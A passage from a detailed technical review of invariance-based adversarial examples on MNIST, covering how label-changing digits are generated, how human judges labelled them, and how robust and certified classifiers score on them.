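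The generative model in step 4 saves a person from having to look through all these candidates for the smallest one that shows a new digit. It comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to turn random numbers into images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Here the generator also takes a class as input, so it can produce 3s specifically. Jacobsen and colleagues use it to score how likely a candidate is as an image of a given class. They borrow the approach from Defense-GAN and the Robust Manifold Defense, two defences against adversarial examples that look for the generator's closest match to an image. A candidate counts as a likely 3 if the generator can nearly reproduce it when given the class 3.

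They give no formula for the score and no rule for weighing it against the number of changed pixels. The result also depends on which class the score measures. In the example, scoring candidates as 3s, the target's class, would favour the two-pixel change. Erasing B alone makes a 9 by changing one pixel, but the attack would find this change only if it also scored candidates as 9s. So the size of a successful change is only an upper limit on the label-changing distance ε*(x).

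Selecting groups this way halved the L0 distortion on average. Jacobsen and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from random test images, changing a mean of 25.9 pixels and a median of 25. That is about 3% of the pixels in an MNIST image, and fewer than the 40 pixels by which the two identical strokes differed before alignment.

These images are close to the originals only in L0. Each changed pixel moves by more than 0.5, so they lie outside an L∞ ball of radius 0.3 or 0.4. Changing 25 pixels by between 0.5 and 1 each produces a change with an L2 norm between 2.5 and 5. Training a model to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3 guarantees nothing about such images, and the model's mistakes on them do not show that its defence covers the wrong region.

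### Changing every pixel a little

Under L∞, changing one pixel does not use up any of the allowance for the others. Copying an unnecessary tail costs nothing, so the L∞ attack needs no groups and no generative model. It chooses a target image t, aligned as before, and moves every pixel of x towards the corresponding pixel of t by at most ε:

- if |tᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, the new pixel is tᵢ
- if tᵢ is higher than xᵢ by more than ε, the new pixel is xᵢ + ε
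- if tᵢ is lower than xᵢ by more than ε, the new pixel is xᵢ − ε

No other image in the ball is closer to t, because every pixel has moved as far towards its target as the limit allows. The result also stays in the range from 0 to 1, since each new value lies between two values already in that range.

Jacobsen and colleagues used ε = 0.3 in 2019. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked at 0.4, the radius used for Zhang and colleagues' certified model. The table shows what happens to single pixels at both radii, where 0 is white background and 1 is black ink.

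| Source pixel | Target pixel | Result at ε = 0.3 | Result at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the larger radius, a black pixel can lighten to a mid-grey of 0.6 but not to white, and a white pixel can darken to 0.4 but not to black. The attack therefore cannot fully erase an old stroke or draw a new one at full intensity.

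The old stroke also stays darker than the new one. A stroke that should disappear ends at 1 − ε and a stroke that should appear ends at ε, so the difference between them is 1 − 2ε. This is 0.4 at a radius of 0.3, 0.2 at a radius of 0.4, and zero at a radius of 0.5. How people read the result also depends on the strokes that both digits share, which stay fully black, and on how much contrast a reader needs to see a line. Still, the attack should probably work much better at 0.4 than at 0.3, because the difference is halved.

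The L0 attack accepts whichever image of another class is nearest. For L∞, Jacobsen and colleagues restricted the search to particular classes because they found that this produced more convincing images. For instance, they always match a 1 with a 7 or a 4. It helps that both can be drawn by adding strokes to a 1, since a faint grey line is easy to see on a blank background. Turning an 8 into a 3 is harder because the left side has to disappear, but its pixel values stay at 0.6 or 0.7.

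Anyone reimplementing the method must also decide how to rank the possible targets within a class. L∞ distance is of little use because MNIST pixels are mostly near 0 or 1. A single pixel that is black in one image and white in the other brings the distance close to 1, and nearly any two different digits have such a pixel. Jacobsen and colleagues do not name the distance they used for this step. L2 would be a reasonable choice, as would the L2 distance that remains after the pixels have moved as far as the limit allows.

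At either radius, a purely black or white pixel cannot cross 0.5, so the toy model that thresholds its input can detect the new digit only through pixels that were already grey.

### Editing digits by hand

A person can often see a smaller or clearer change than the search finds. In the coarse 8 above, most people would notice that opening the lower loop makes a 9. Tramèr and colleagues therefore built an image editor that lets a person change single pixels while keeping the total change within the chosen norm limit. One of them altered 50 random test images until each seemed to show a different digit, and they found this more effective than the automated attack.

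They compare their approach to work on text by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change what a document means with as few edits as possible. In both cases people decide what the smallest meaningful change would be, which is hard to automate. The drawback is that the result depends on the editor's skill and patience. The edits also reflect that editor's idea of what a 9 looks like, so other people still need to confirm the new labels.

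The public repository of Tramèr and colleagues contains the code for generating L0 and L∞ examples, in separate folders. It also has a notebook that loads precomputed examples, so a tester can score a new model without running the search. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) reused the algorithm and the handmade images in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, and they report that the editor is not publicly available. They count 100 handmade images, while Tramèr and colleagues report 50, possibly because each source image had an L0 and an L∞ version.

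The editor should be easy to rebuild. For L∞, it only has to keep each pixel within ε of its original value. For L0, it has to count the pixels that differ from the original and block changes to any others once the count reaches the limit. The edits themselves would be harder to reproduce, because nobody else would make quite the same ones.

### Why the attack ignores the model

PGD follows the gradient of the model's loss, so it produces different images for each model. The search and the handmade procedure use no output from the classifier under test, since the generative model that scores the L0 candidates is a separate network. The only requirement is that the classifier labels the original image correctly, which is part of the definition of an invariance adversarial example, and models with 99% accuracy nearly always do. Both methods produce label-changing images, and running a model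 on such an image shows whether it is also an invariance adversarial example for that model.

Tramèr and colleagues chose images that do not depend on the model mainly because human labels are expensive. If ten people each label 100 such images, their 1,000 judgements can be used to test six models. If every model has its own images, testing all six takes 6,000 judgements, and each retrained model needs another 1,000. Rauter and colleagues point out that, during training, sensitivity examples have to be regenerated as the model's weights change, whereas a set of label-changing images can be made once and used throughout.

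Using the same images also makes it easier to compare models, but it can hide errors. In the coarse example, a model might correctly recognize the two-pixel 3 and still label the one-pixel 9 as an 8. An attack that supplies only the 3 would miss this error. A search that used the model's predictions might find worse cases, because it could try many label-changing images and keep one that the model gets wrong. But people would have to confirm that the label had really changed.

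How much a tester loses this way depends on the model. If a certified model provably keeps its prediction throughout the ball around x, then any label-changing image in that ball is an error, and a search that consulted the model could not do better. An undefended model changes its prediction easily, so it may recognize one label-changing image and miss another nearby. The fixed set of images is therefore more likely to understate the worst-case errors of undefended models than those of certified ones. It compares the models fairly on those particular images, but the gap between them may not match the gap in the worst case.

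### Speed, pixels and uneven classes

Jacobsen and colleagues report that the search takes several minutes per image under either norm, mostly to find the nearest image. At five minutes each, 1,000 images would take about three and a half days on one machine. The researchers had not tried to speed up the search but expected that someone could.

The time is unsurprising given the number of comparisons. For a typical source image there are about 54,000 training images of other classes. Whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 in each direction give 13 × 13, or 169, positions, and rotations in steps of 5 degrees give 9 angles. That makes about 82 million transformed images to compare with a single source, before any shearing or resizing. These step sizes are illustrative, since Jacobsen and colleagues do not give theirs. A faster version could first discard training images that are far from x before any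 transformation, but it might lose some that would have aligned well.

A faster algorithm would not help with datasets where comparing pixels is meaningless. MNIST digits are centred on a blank background, so the difference between two aligned digits consists mostly of strokes, and a group of neighbouring pixels is often a recognizable part of a stroke. Two photographs of different animals also differ in background, lighting and pose. The nearest photograph of another class might just have a similar sky, and copying a group of its pixels would paste in a meaningless patch. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is tailored to data like MNIST. Later work on photographs uses other methods, including gradient-based generation.

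Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of MNIST classes easier to attack than others, and concluded that it may be difficult to set one radius for the whole dataset. This fits the earlier observation that ε*(x) varies from image to image, although the attack's success rate does not measure ε*(x) directly. A pair could be hard to attack because the digits are far apart or because the search is bad at finding the right edit. For L∞, the second explanation seems likely for at least some pairs, because the attack always moves towards one particular training image, while a person could draw whatever shape fits best.

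The attack also provides no way to check whether it has succeeded. It is meant to move the image into the target's class, but the finished image contains only part of the target, and people may still see the old digit or none at all. Rauter and colleagues concluded that the algorithm does not determine the labels correctly, so they had ten people label 500 of its images and gave each image the label that most of the participants chose. They describe the algorithm's label as that of the "starting input". If this means the source image, the label should be wrong whenever the attack succeeds, so their finding may be due more to which label they used than to the images.

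## Establishing the new label with human judges

The automated attack produces an image and an intended digit, but only people can judge whether the image now shows that digit. A program that could decide this for every image would be a perfect digit classifier, which nobody has. An ordinary classifier with 99% accuracy on clean digits is not a safe substitute, because many altered images lie between two digits, and accuracy on clean digits is little evidence of accuracy on those. If an undefended network supplied the labels, a robust model would also be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with that network, even when the robust model was right. The generative model's scores for the L0 candidates are also only a rough guide to how people will label them.

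Tramèr and colleagues therefore define success without reference to any model. An attack succeeds if at least 70% of the people who label the altered image choose the same digit, and that digit is not the original one. (In one place they write "more than" instead of "at least", which matters when exactly seven people out of ten agree.)

### Forty people, 100 digits each

Forty people each labelled 100 digits. Half were unmodified MNIST digits, and half were a random sample of the altered images. The full set of altered images included 100 from each automated attack (L0, L∞ at 0.3 and L∞ at 0.4) and handmade edits of 50 random test digits. Jacobsen and colleagues described the same setup in 2019, also with 40 people, but without the handmade images or the larger L∞ radius.

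Neither paper reports how many people saw each image, but the totals allow a rough estimate. Forty people labelling 50 altered images each make 2,000 judgements, an average of ten for each of the 200 altered images in the 2019 study. The 2020 study had at least 350 altered images, so the same number of judgements would average fewer than six per image. With five votes, meeting a 70% threshold requires four out of five, or 80%.

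By the same calculation, each of the 100 unmodified digits received about 20 votes. The evaluators agreed unanimously on 98 of the digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. That is about two stray answers in 2,000, so carelessness is not a plausible explanation for disagreement about the altered images.

| Images | Share on which people switched to a new digit |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
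| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ at 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| L∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ at 0.4, handmade | 88% |

Editing by hand made little difference at a radius of 0.3. If the 26% is 13 images out of 50, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 40%, which includes the automated rate. At 0.4 the gap between the manual and automated rates is far too large to be chance. A person could usually produce a new digit at that radius, so most of the automated attack's failures there probably come from its search rather than from the distance between digits. At 0.3 the person mostly failed too, as one would expect from the stronger contrast between old and new strokes at the smaller radius.

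The L∞ rates also give estimates of p, the share of test images with a label-changing image within the radius. These estimates are roughly a quarter at a radius of 0.3 and nearly 90% at 0.4, and both are likely too low. The L0 rate does not give p at any one radius, because the L0 attack changes more pixels in some digits than in others.

### Counts that do not add up

The published counts for the L0 attack are inconsistent. Tramèr and colleagues write that, at the 70% threshold, people saw a new digit in 55 of the 100 images, saw the old digit in 34 and reached no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18 at the same threshold, which adds up to 100, but the success rate in their table is 55%. Their text and table also differ for L∞. In the text, the label changed for 14 images and stayed the same for 74, which leaves 12 without consensus, but the success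 rate in the table is 21%.

The higher figures probably come from a different voting rule. Before scoring any models, both papers split the altered images into successes and failures by plurality, which assigns each image the label with the most votes even if that label falls short of 70%. Images without consensus therefore also count as successes or failures. If seven of the 18 L0 images without consensus were assigned a new digit, the figure would rise from 48 to 55. If seven of the 12 L∞ images without consensus were, it would rise from 14 to 21.

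The model scores support this explanation because they are percentages of the successful images, so they indicate how many there were. One model in the 2020 paper agreed with the human label on 80% of the L0 successes. That is 44 images out of 55, whereas no whole number of images out of 48 rounds to 80%. For the L∞ attack, Jacobsen and colleagues report only one correct answer across all the models and give the model that produced it a score of 5%. One image out of 21 is 4.8%, but one out of 14 would be 7%.

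It seems that someone replaced 48 with the plurality count of 55 in the later text and left the description of the threshold unchanged. This is an inference. Tramèr and colleagues released their images with the human-assigned labels, so one could test the figure of 55 by counting how many of those labels differ from the original ones. Recovering the 48 would require the individual votes.

The rule behind the 88% for handmade images is also unclear. According to the text, at least 70% of people agreed on the new label for each of these images, but the same claim is made about the 55 L0 images. If the 88% is a plurality count, the share of images that reached the 70% threshold may be lower.

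### One set of votes, two success rates

Suppose that ten people label five altered versions of an 8, and that they vote like this:

| Image | Votes for 8 | Votes for 3 | Votes for 9 | Result at 70% | Result by plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 0 | changed to 3 | changed to 3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | no consensus | changed to 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | no consensus | changed to 3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 | no consensus | unchanged |
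| E | 8 | 1 | 1 | unchanged | unchanged |

The attack succeeds on 20% of the images at the 70% threshold and on 60% by plurality.

Image C is harder to label because seven of the ten people no longer see an 8, but only four of them see a 3 and the other three see a 9. Plurality makes 3 the true label, so a model that answers 8 or 9 is wrong, even though three people chose each of those answers.

The threshold is the better rule for showing that a radius is too large, because that requires images whose new label is hard to dispute. A contested image should then count as a failed attack. Plurality discards fewer images, which matters when each one needs ten judgements. In the published study, the choice matters much more for L∞ than for L0. If the reconstruction above is right, contested images make up seven of the 55 L0 successes but seven of the 21 L∞ successes at 0.3, so a third of the images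 used to score the models at that radius would lack a 70% majority.

A threshold is also noisy when there are few votes. If 70% of all readers would see a 3 in an image, a random panel of ten produces seven or more votes for 3 only about 65% of the time. If 60% would see a 3, the panel does so about 38% of the time. These errors partly cancel out in a success rate over 100 images, but the label of any one borderline image depends partly on who happens to be on the panel.

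### The 2023 relabelling

Rauter and colleagues also chose labels by plurality when ten people relabelled their 500 algorithmic images. The paper doesn't report a minimum vote share, a rule for ties or how often the ten people agreed. An image like C would have entered the training data as an ordinary 3.

The success rates above suggest roughly how many of the "algorithm-defined" labels were wrong. If the "starting input" is the source image, which is the natural reading, the label would be wrong for about 21% of the L∞ images at 0.3 and about 55% of the L0 images. If it is the training image that the attack moves towards, the label is wrong whenever the attack fails, which is for at least 79% of the L∞ images and at least 45% of the L0 images.

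Many of the labels are wrong on either reading, so asking people was the right decision. Rauter and colleagues could have cleared up the ambiguity by reporting how many human labels differed from the algorithm's.

### What a sound protocol needs

Judges need to be able to answer "no digit". The definition of an invariance adversarial example excludes images that belong to no class, but neither description of the MNIST study mentions such an option. Without it, a person who sees only a smudge has to guess, and a few matching guesses can produce a plurality. It is also impossible, without that option, to tell which of the 18 contested L0 images seem to show two digits and which seem to show none.

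One precedent is *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which proposes a contest where attackers try to fool classifiers that separate birds from bicycles. A panel of human judges decides what each submitted picture shows, and ambiguous pictures are invalid. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which uses natural images, instead required judges to guess a label for every image but let them mark their confidence as low.

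Researchers should fix the voting rule before collecting votes, because otherwise they can choose between 14% and 21% after seeing both. The rule also has to cover cases where no label has a majority. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), a study of text classifiers, takes the majority of five crowd workers' answers and, for its news dataset, counts an example without a majority as incorrectly classified. For label-changing digits, the cautious equivalent is to count the attack as a failure.

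The number of human labels to collect per image depends on the budget. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) divided 10,000 test images into 400 assignments and gave each to one annotator, so every altered image received a single label. This covers ten times as many images as a panel of ten would with the same number of judgements, and is a reasonable way to estimate an overall rate. But a single label can't show whether people would disagree about the image or the annotator was careless, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model got a particular image wrong.

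When several people label each image, it helps to publish how their votes split. *Defuse* (2021), which uses human labels for generated digits, reports the share of annotators who chose the winning label for each image. Agreement was generally high, but slightly lower for images from regions where the classifier makes mistakes, which are the images on which a tester most needs a reliable label. Published votes would also have settled the question of 48 or 55.

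Clean controls show whether the judges are paying attention and whether the original labels are sound. The 100 unmodified MNIST digits worked well for both purposes. Controls matter even more when the starting images are synthetic, as in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020). In that study, people first voted on whether each unaltered image showed its intended class, and the researchers discarded those that failed. People then voted on whether the altered version still showed the same class. That question suits a study of changes that are meant to preserve the label, but it cannot establish a new label. For example, Image C would get seven votes out of ten for "changed" with no agreement on its new class.

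Finally, the judges should be people who did not make the images. Someone who edits an image knows the original digit and the intended one, and may see the new digit where others would not. The researcher who made the handmade MNIST images tried to produce a new digit every time, but at a radius of 0.3 the judges saw one in only 26% of the images.

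## Testing robust and certified models on the changed digits

Tramèr and colleagues used the altered digits that people had labelled to test six models, each with 99% accuracy on ordinary test digits. They kept only the images that people had labelled as a different digit from the original, and counted how often each model gave the same new label.

- **Undefended:** a ResNet-18, which is a standard 18-layer image network, with no robustness method.
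- **L0 Sparse:** a defence by Bafna and colleagues that uses a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes to a small number of pixels.
- **ABS (analysis by synthesis):** the model of Schott and colleagues, which learns a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image.
- **Binary-ABS:** the same model with every pixel first rounded to 0 or 1.
- **L∞ PGD:** adversarial training by the method of Madry and colleagues at an L∞ radius of 0.3.
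- **L2 PGD:** the same method at an L2 radius of 2.

The table sets each model's agreement with human labels beside its ordinary robust accuracy, which still counts the original label as correct.

| Model | Robust accuracy, L0 (25 pixels) | Agreement, L0 | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, L∞ 0.3 | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.4 | Agreement, L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
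| L0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19%* | 0% | 27%* |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| L∞ PGD | 0% | 56%* | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%* |
| L2 PGD | 40% | 27%* | 1% | 5%* | 0% | 19%* |

An asterisk means the images lie outside the limits the defence was built for. For example, L2 PGD trains against changes of length 2, but a typical L0 image is at least 2.5 away from its original in L2. Its 27% score shows that it misclassifies these images, but not that its radius was too large. Tramèr and colleagues say such scores should not count as attacks on the defence. ABS has no asterisks even though its robust accuracy at 0.4 is zero, so a missing asterisk seems to reflect the designers' aim rather than the model's actual robustness.

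The two kinds of score also cover different sets of images. Binary-ABS has 60% robust accuracy at 0.4 on ordinary test images and 8% agreement on the images that people relabelled. The 8% excludes altered images on which people kept the old digit, where the model would presumably do much better. The L∞ robust accuracies of ABS and Binary-ABS come from Schott and colleagues, and a stronger attack might lower them.

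The 2020 scores can also include errors other than invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues count a model as wrong whenever it fails to give the new label, so if people now read an altered 8 as a 3, a model that answers 9 is counted as wrong even though it didn't keep the original label. Jacobsen and colleagues write that every wrong answer in their 2019 scores was the original label.

### Do more robust models agree less with people?

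Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the models with the most L0 robustness, which they name as L0 Sparse, Binary-ABS and L2 PGD, agree least with people on the L0 images. The table only partly supports this. ABS has slightly higher L0 robust accuracy than L2 PGD (43% against 40%) and agrees with people more than twice as often. Binary-ABS has the highest L0 robustness but agrees with people more often than L0 Sparse and L2 PGD do. The rank correlation between L0 robustness and agreement is about −0.4 across the six models, and about −0.1 without the undefended model. The L0 scores therefore support a gap in agreement between the defended models and this undefended one, but they do not show that agreement falls steadily as robustness rises.

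The L∞ scores fit the conclusion better. Binary-ABS and L∞ PGD are the only models with substantial robust accuracy at 0.3, and neither gave the new label to any altered image at that radius. At 0.4, only Binary-ABS is still robust, and it has the lowest agreement.

### From percentages to images

The percentages come from small sets of 55 images for L0, 21 for L∞ at 0.3 and 37 for L∞ at 0.4. This table shows them as counts of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals for the underlying rates.

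| Model | L0 (of 55) | L∞ 0.3 (of 21) | L∞ 0.4 (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 44 (68–88%) | 7 (17–55%) | 19 (36–67%) |
| L0 Sparse | 21 (27–51%) | 4 (8–40%) | 10 (15–43%) |
| ABS | 32 (45–70%) | 3 (5–35%) | probably 7 (9–34%) |
| Binary-ABS | 26 (35–60%) | 0 (0–15%) | 3 (3–21%) |
| L∞ PGD | 31 (43–69%) | 0 (0–15%) | 6 (8–31%) |
| L2 PGD | 15 (17–40%) | 1 (1–23%) | 7 (9–34%) |

(The published 18% for ABS at 0.4 fits no whole number out of 37. Six images would be 16% and seven would be 19%, so somebody may have rounded 18.9% down.)

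At a radius of 0.3, the undefended model's 33% is therefore seven images, and L∞ PGD's 0% is none. Both models were tested on the same images, so those seven are the only ones where one model was right and the other wrong. If each model were equally likely to be the one that was right on such an image, a 7–0 split in either direction would happen about 1.6% of the time. The split is therefore reasonable evidence of a real difference. ABS got four fewer images right than the undefended model, which is too small a gap to be reasonable evidence. Even if those four were the only images where the two differed, a 4–0 split in either direction would happen by chance 12.5% of the time.

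Contested labels add to the uncertainty. If seven of the 21 images lack a 70% majority, as the published counts suggest, dropping them would leave Binary-ABS and L∞ PGD with zero correct out of 14. The undefended model could have anywhere from zero to seven correct, depending on which images were dropped. The gaps at 0.4 and under L0 are larger and therefore more reliable. At 0.4, the undefended model classifies 16 more images correctly than Binary-ABS, a difference too large to attribute to chance regardless of how their correct answers overlap.

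### Why the smaller change fools models more often

Every model scores lower on the 0.3 images than on the 0.4 images, even though the 0.3 attack is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the scores cover only successful images, meaning those that people read as a new digit. Among these, a smaller alteration is less likely to change the model's prediction, so the 0.3 images are a harder test.

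The larger radius gives an attacker more errors per 100 attempts, even though the models misclassify a smaller share of the successful images. At 0.3 the attack produced 21 successful images, and the undefended model got 14 of them wrong. At 0.4 it produced 37, and the model got 18 wrong. Errors rise from 21 to 31 for L∞ PGD and from 21 to 34 for Binary-ABS.

### The score to beat

Whether robust models do worse than undefended ones depends partly on the undefended model. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the same five defences in 2019 and got very different baseline scores.

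| Model | L0, 2019 | L0, 2020 | L∞ 0.3, 2019 | L∞ 0.3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 54% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 38% | 0% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 58% | 0% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ PGD | 56% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 PGD | 27% | 27% | 5% | 5% |

Under L0, the defences' scores are the same in 2019 and 2020, but the baseline's score changed by 26 percentage points. This is slightly more than the 24-point gap between the 2020 baseline and L∞ PGD. ABS and L∞ PGD do slightly better than the undefended 2019 baseline. The 2019 paper says in its abstract that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended ones, but its L0 scores show this for only three of the five defences. Its L∞ scores show it for none, because the baseline also got every image wrong.

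The 2020 baseline is a ResNet-18, while Jacobsen and colleagues do not name their baseline network. A better network could explain the change under L0 but not all of the change under L∞, because the scores of two other models also rose there, L0 Sparse from zero to four images and ABS from zero to three. The images, their labels or the evaluation code may also have changed, and neither paper mentions the difference.

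The six models also differ in far more than robustness. ABS is a set of generative models and L0 Sparse relies on a Fourier transform, so a gap between one of them and a ResNet-18 could have many causes. A cleaner comparison would use one architecture and vary only the training radius.

### Varying only the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues also ran that experiment, using PGD to train the architecture of Madry and colleagues at L∞ radii between 0 and 0.4. They trained each model for ten passes over the training data, with 40 PGD steps per image and a third of the full radius during the first pass. They also trained models at L1 radii between 0 and 15, using the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) as a stand-in for L0.

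Ordinary robustness rose with the training radius, as intended:

| L∞ training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The L1 models trained at radii of 5, 10 and 15 had robust accuracies of 41%, 59% and 65% against L0 changes of up to 25 pixels.

By contrast, models trained at larger L∞ radii agreed with human labels less often on the L∞ images, and models trained at larger L1 radii agreed less often on the L0 images. This is the best evidence in either paper that robust training causes the extra errors, since the models in each group were meant to differ only in radius. But the evidence comes from the same few dozen images, so small differences between neighbouring radii mean little.

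Robustness barely extends beyond the training radius. A model trained at 0.3 has 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4. Excess invariance extends further. A model trained at 0.2 makes more errors than an undefended one on the label-changing images at 0.3 and 0.4, even though PGD fools it on 94% of test images at 0.3 and all of them at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues report that even models robust only to changes below 0.1 are more vulnerable to label-changing images than undefended models.

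These two findings are compatible because robust accuracy depends on the worst image in the ball. PGD succeeds if it finds any image in the ball that changes the model's prediction, while the agreement score depends on one particular image, chosen because people read it as a new digit. A model trained at 0.2 can change its prediction in some directions and keep it in the direction that leads to the new digit.

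The same is probably true of the L1 models. Changing 25 pixels by 0.5 to 1 each gives an L1 distance of 12.5 to 25. A typical L0 image is therefore well outside the ball for a model trained at radius 5, and often outside the ball for a model trained at radius 15.

This result shows a limit to what a smaller radius can achieve. The dichotomy applies only when the radius reaches the label-changing distance. At 0.1, few digits can be that close to another class, because an existing stroke can fade only to a pixel value of 0.9 and a new one can reach only 0.1. Training at this radius therefore enforces almost no labels that people would call wrong, yet the model still makes more errors at larger distances. The training must therefore be changing which properties of the image the model relies on.

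### How a certificate comes about

For the certified model, Tramèr and colleagues used a network that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained with CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). CROWN-IBP builds on interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts with an interval of possible values for each pixel and calculates an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. IBP ends with a lower bound on each margin, the score of the correct digit minus the score of another digit. If all nine lower bounds are positive, the network classifies every image in the ball as the correct digit.

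Suppose a margin equals 2a − b − 0.5, where a is an ink pixel at 1 and b is a background pixel at 0. The margin on the original image is 1.5. At a radius of 0.4 it can fall by at most 0.4 × (2 + 1) = 1.2, so it stays at or above 0.3 and the other digit cannot score higher. At a radius of 0.5 the margin could fall to zero, and the proof would fail.

In a deep network, the intervals become wider than necessary because IBP treats neurons as if they could all take their worst values at once. If two neurons both equal a, their difference is always zero, but at radius 0.4 IBP allows anything from −0.8 to 0.8. CROWN is a slower method that works backwards from the output with linear bounds and keeps track of some of these dependencies. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the last step. On MNIST, training begins with these tighter bounds and gradually switches to plain intervals.

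The training loss contains the bound, so the network learns to be easy to certify by that method, and a different verifier can certify far fewer images. For one small MNIST network trained with IBP at 0.4, IBP could not certify 16.76% of test images, while CROWN, usually the tighter method, could not certify 99.57%. A certificate proves that no attack exists within the norm ball, whichever method produced it, but a missing certificate is only weak evidence that one does.

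Zhang and colleagues trained their largest model at 0.4 with three different weights on ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy at 0.4 was between 87.3% and 87.9%, and accuracy on clean digits was between 97.2% and 98.2%. Accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack was between 89.6% and 90.5%. Each model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under PGD, so the uncertainty is unusually small, at about three points.

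### The certified model on digits that changed

Tramèr and colleagues ran this pretrained model on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those on which people still saw the old digit. Its output matched the original label on 96 images and the human label on 63 (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 handmade images, it matched the human label on six (12%).

These scores depend almost entirely on the attack. People gave a new label to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. A program that always kept the old label would agree with people on the remaining 63% and 12%, which are the certified model's scores. The model is therefore consistently repeating the old label rather than guessing, although Tramèr and colleagues describe the 12% as no better than chance. A better attack would push the model's agreement with people towards zero.

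If people assigned 37 of the 100 automated images to a new digit, the model was right on at most 5% of those changed images, slightly below the 8% of Binary-ABS and far below the 51% of the undefended model. This follows because it departed from the original label on only four of the 100 images. It had to depart from that label to get a changed image right, and each departure on an unchanged image made it wrong. With 63 agreements overall, it could therefore have recognized at most two of the new digits, and with 60 it would have recognized none.

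The counting bound R + p − 1 can be computed without running the model. With a certified accuracy of 87% and label-changing images for 37% of digits, at least 24% of test images are open to an invariance error. With the handmade rate of 88%, the bound rises to 75%. That rate comes from only 50 images, but even the lower end of its confidence interval, 76%, would give a bound of 63%.

### What the proof still guarantees

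The test results are consistent with the proof. The model gives the original label to every altered image in the ball around a certified digit, and that label is wrong only if people now read a different digit. The certificate is still useful because it rules out every sensitivity error in the ball, meaning any case where the model's prediction changes but the true label does not.

Zhang and colleagues call verified error, the share of test images without a certificate, a guaranteed upper bound on test error under any L∞ perturbation within the radius. This is true if the original label stays correct throughout the ball. But if "error" means disagreement with people about the altered image, a verified error of 12% is not an upper bound, because the error rate on the handmade images was 88%.

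A model with lower verified error can then make more mistakes. The last column of the table gives 1 − p, calculated from the success rates for handmade images. This is the highest robust accuracy a model can reach if it agrees with people on every image.

| Radius certified | Radius in training | Best certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP | Ceiling for a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 97.8% | not measured |
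| 0.2 | 0.4 | 95.9% | not measured |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 93.0% | about 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 87.9% | about 12% |

At a radius of 0.4, Zhang and colleagues reduced verified error from the previous best of 15.01% to 12.06%. Both results correspond to verified accuracy far above the ceiling. The newer model is certified on about three more images in every hundred, but most balls at this radius contain an image whose true digit differs from the original, and a model certified on such a ball must misclassify that image.

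The evidence at 0.3 is weaker but supports the same conclusion. With a certified accuracy of 93% and a handmade success rate of 26%, at least 19% of images are at risk. The bound falls to 7% if we count only the 14% of automated images for which Jacobsen and colleagues report a 70% majority.

The table also shows that a model's certified radius can be smaller than the radius used in training. The models certified at 0.2 and 0.3 were trained at 0.4. Since excess invariance comes from training, certifying a model at a smaller radius afterwards does not remove it.

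### Radii in recent work

MNIST is still a common test for certification. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) measures robust accuracy at L∞ radii of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) uses 0.1 and 0.3, but it certifies variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images and do not predict a digit. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) takes classifiers trained at 0.3 and verifies them at 0.2.

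None of these radii reaches 0.4, where the case against certified accuracy is strongest. A radius of 0.1 is probably safe for most digits. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 study measured how often the label changes at 0.2, so the highest certified accuracy a perfect classifier could reach there is unknown. The new verifier in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* certifies a CROWN-IBP model on 88.3% of 300 test images at 0.2. The counting bound would show an invariance problem there only if more than about 12% of digits had a label-changing image within 0.2. That seems unlikely, because a person editing by hand changed the label of 26% of digits at 0.3, where the contrast between old and new strokes is a third lower than at 0.2. But the models were trained at 0.3, and the sweep suggests that they would still make extra errors on label-changing images beyond 0.2.

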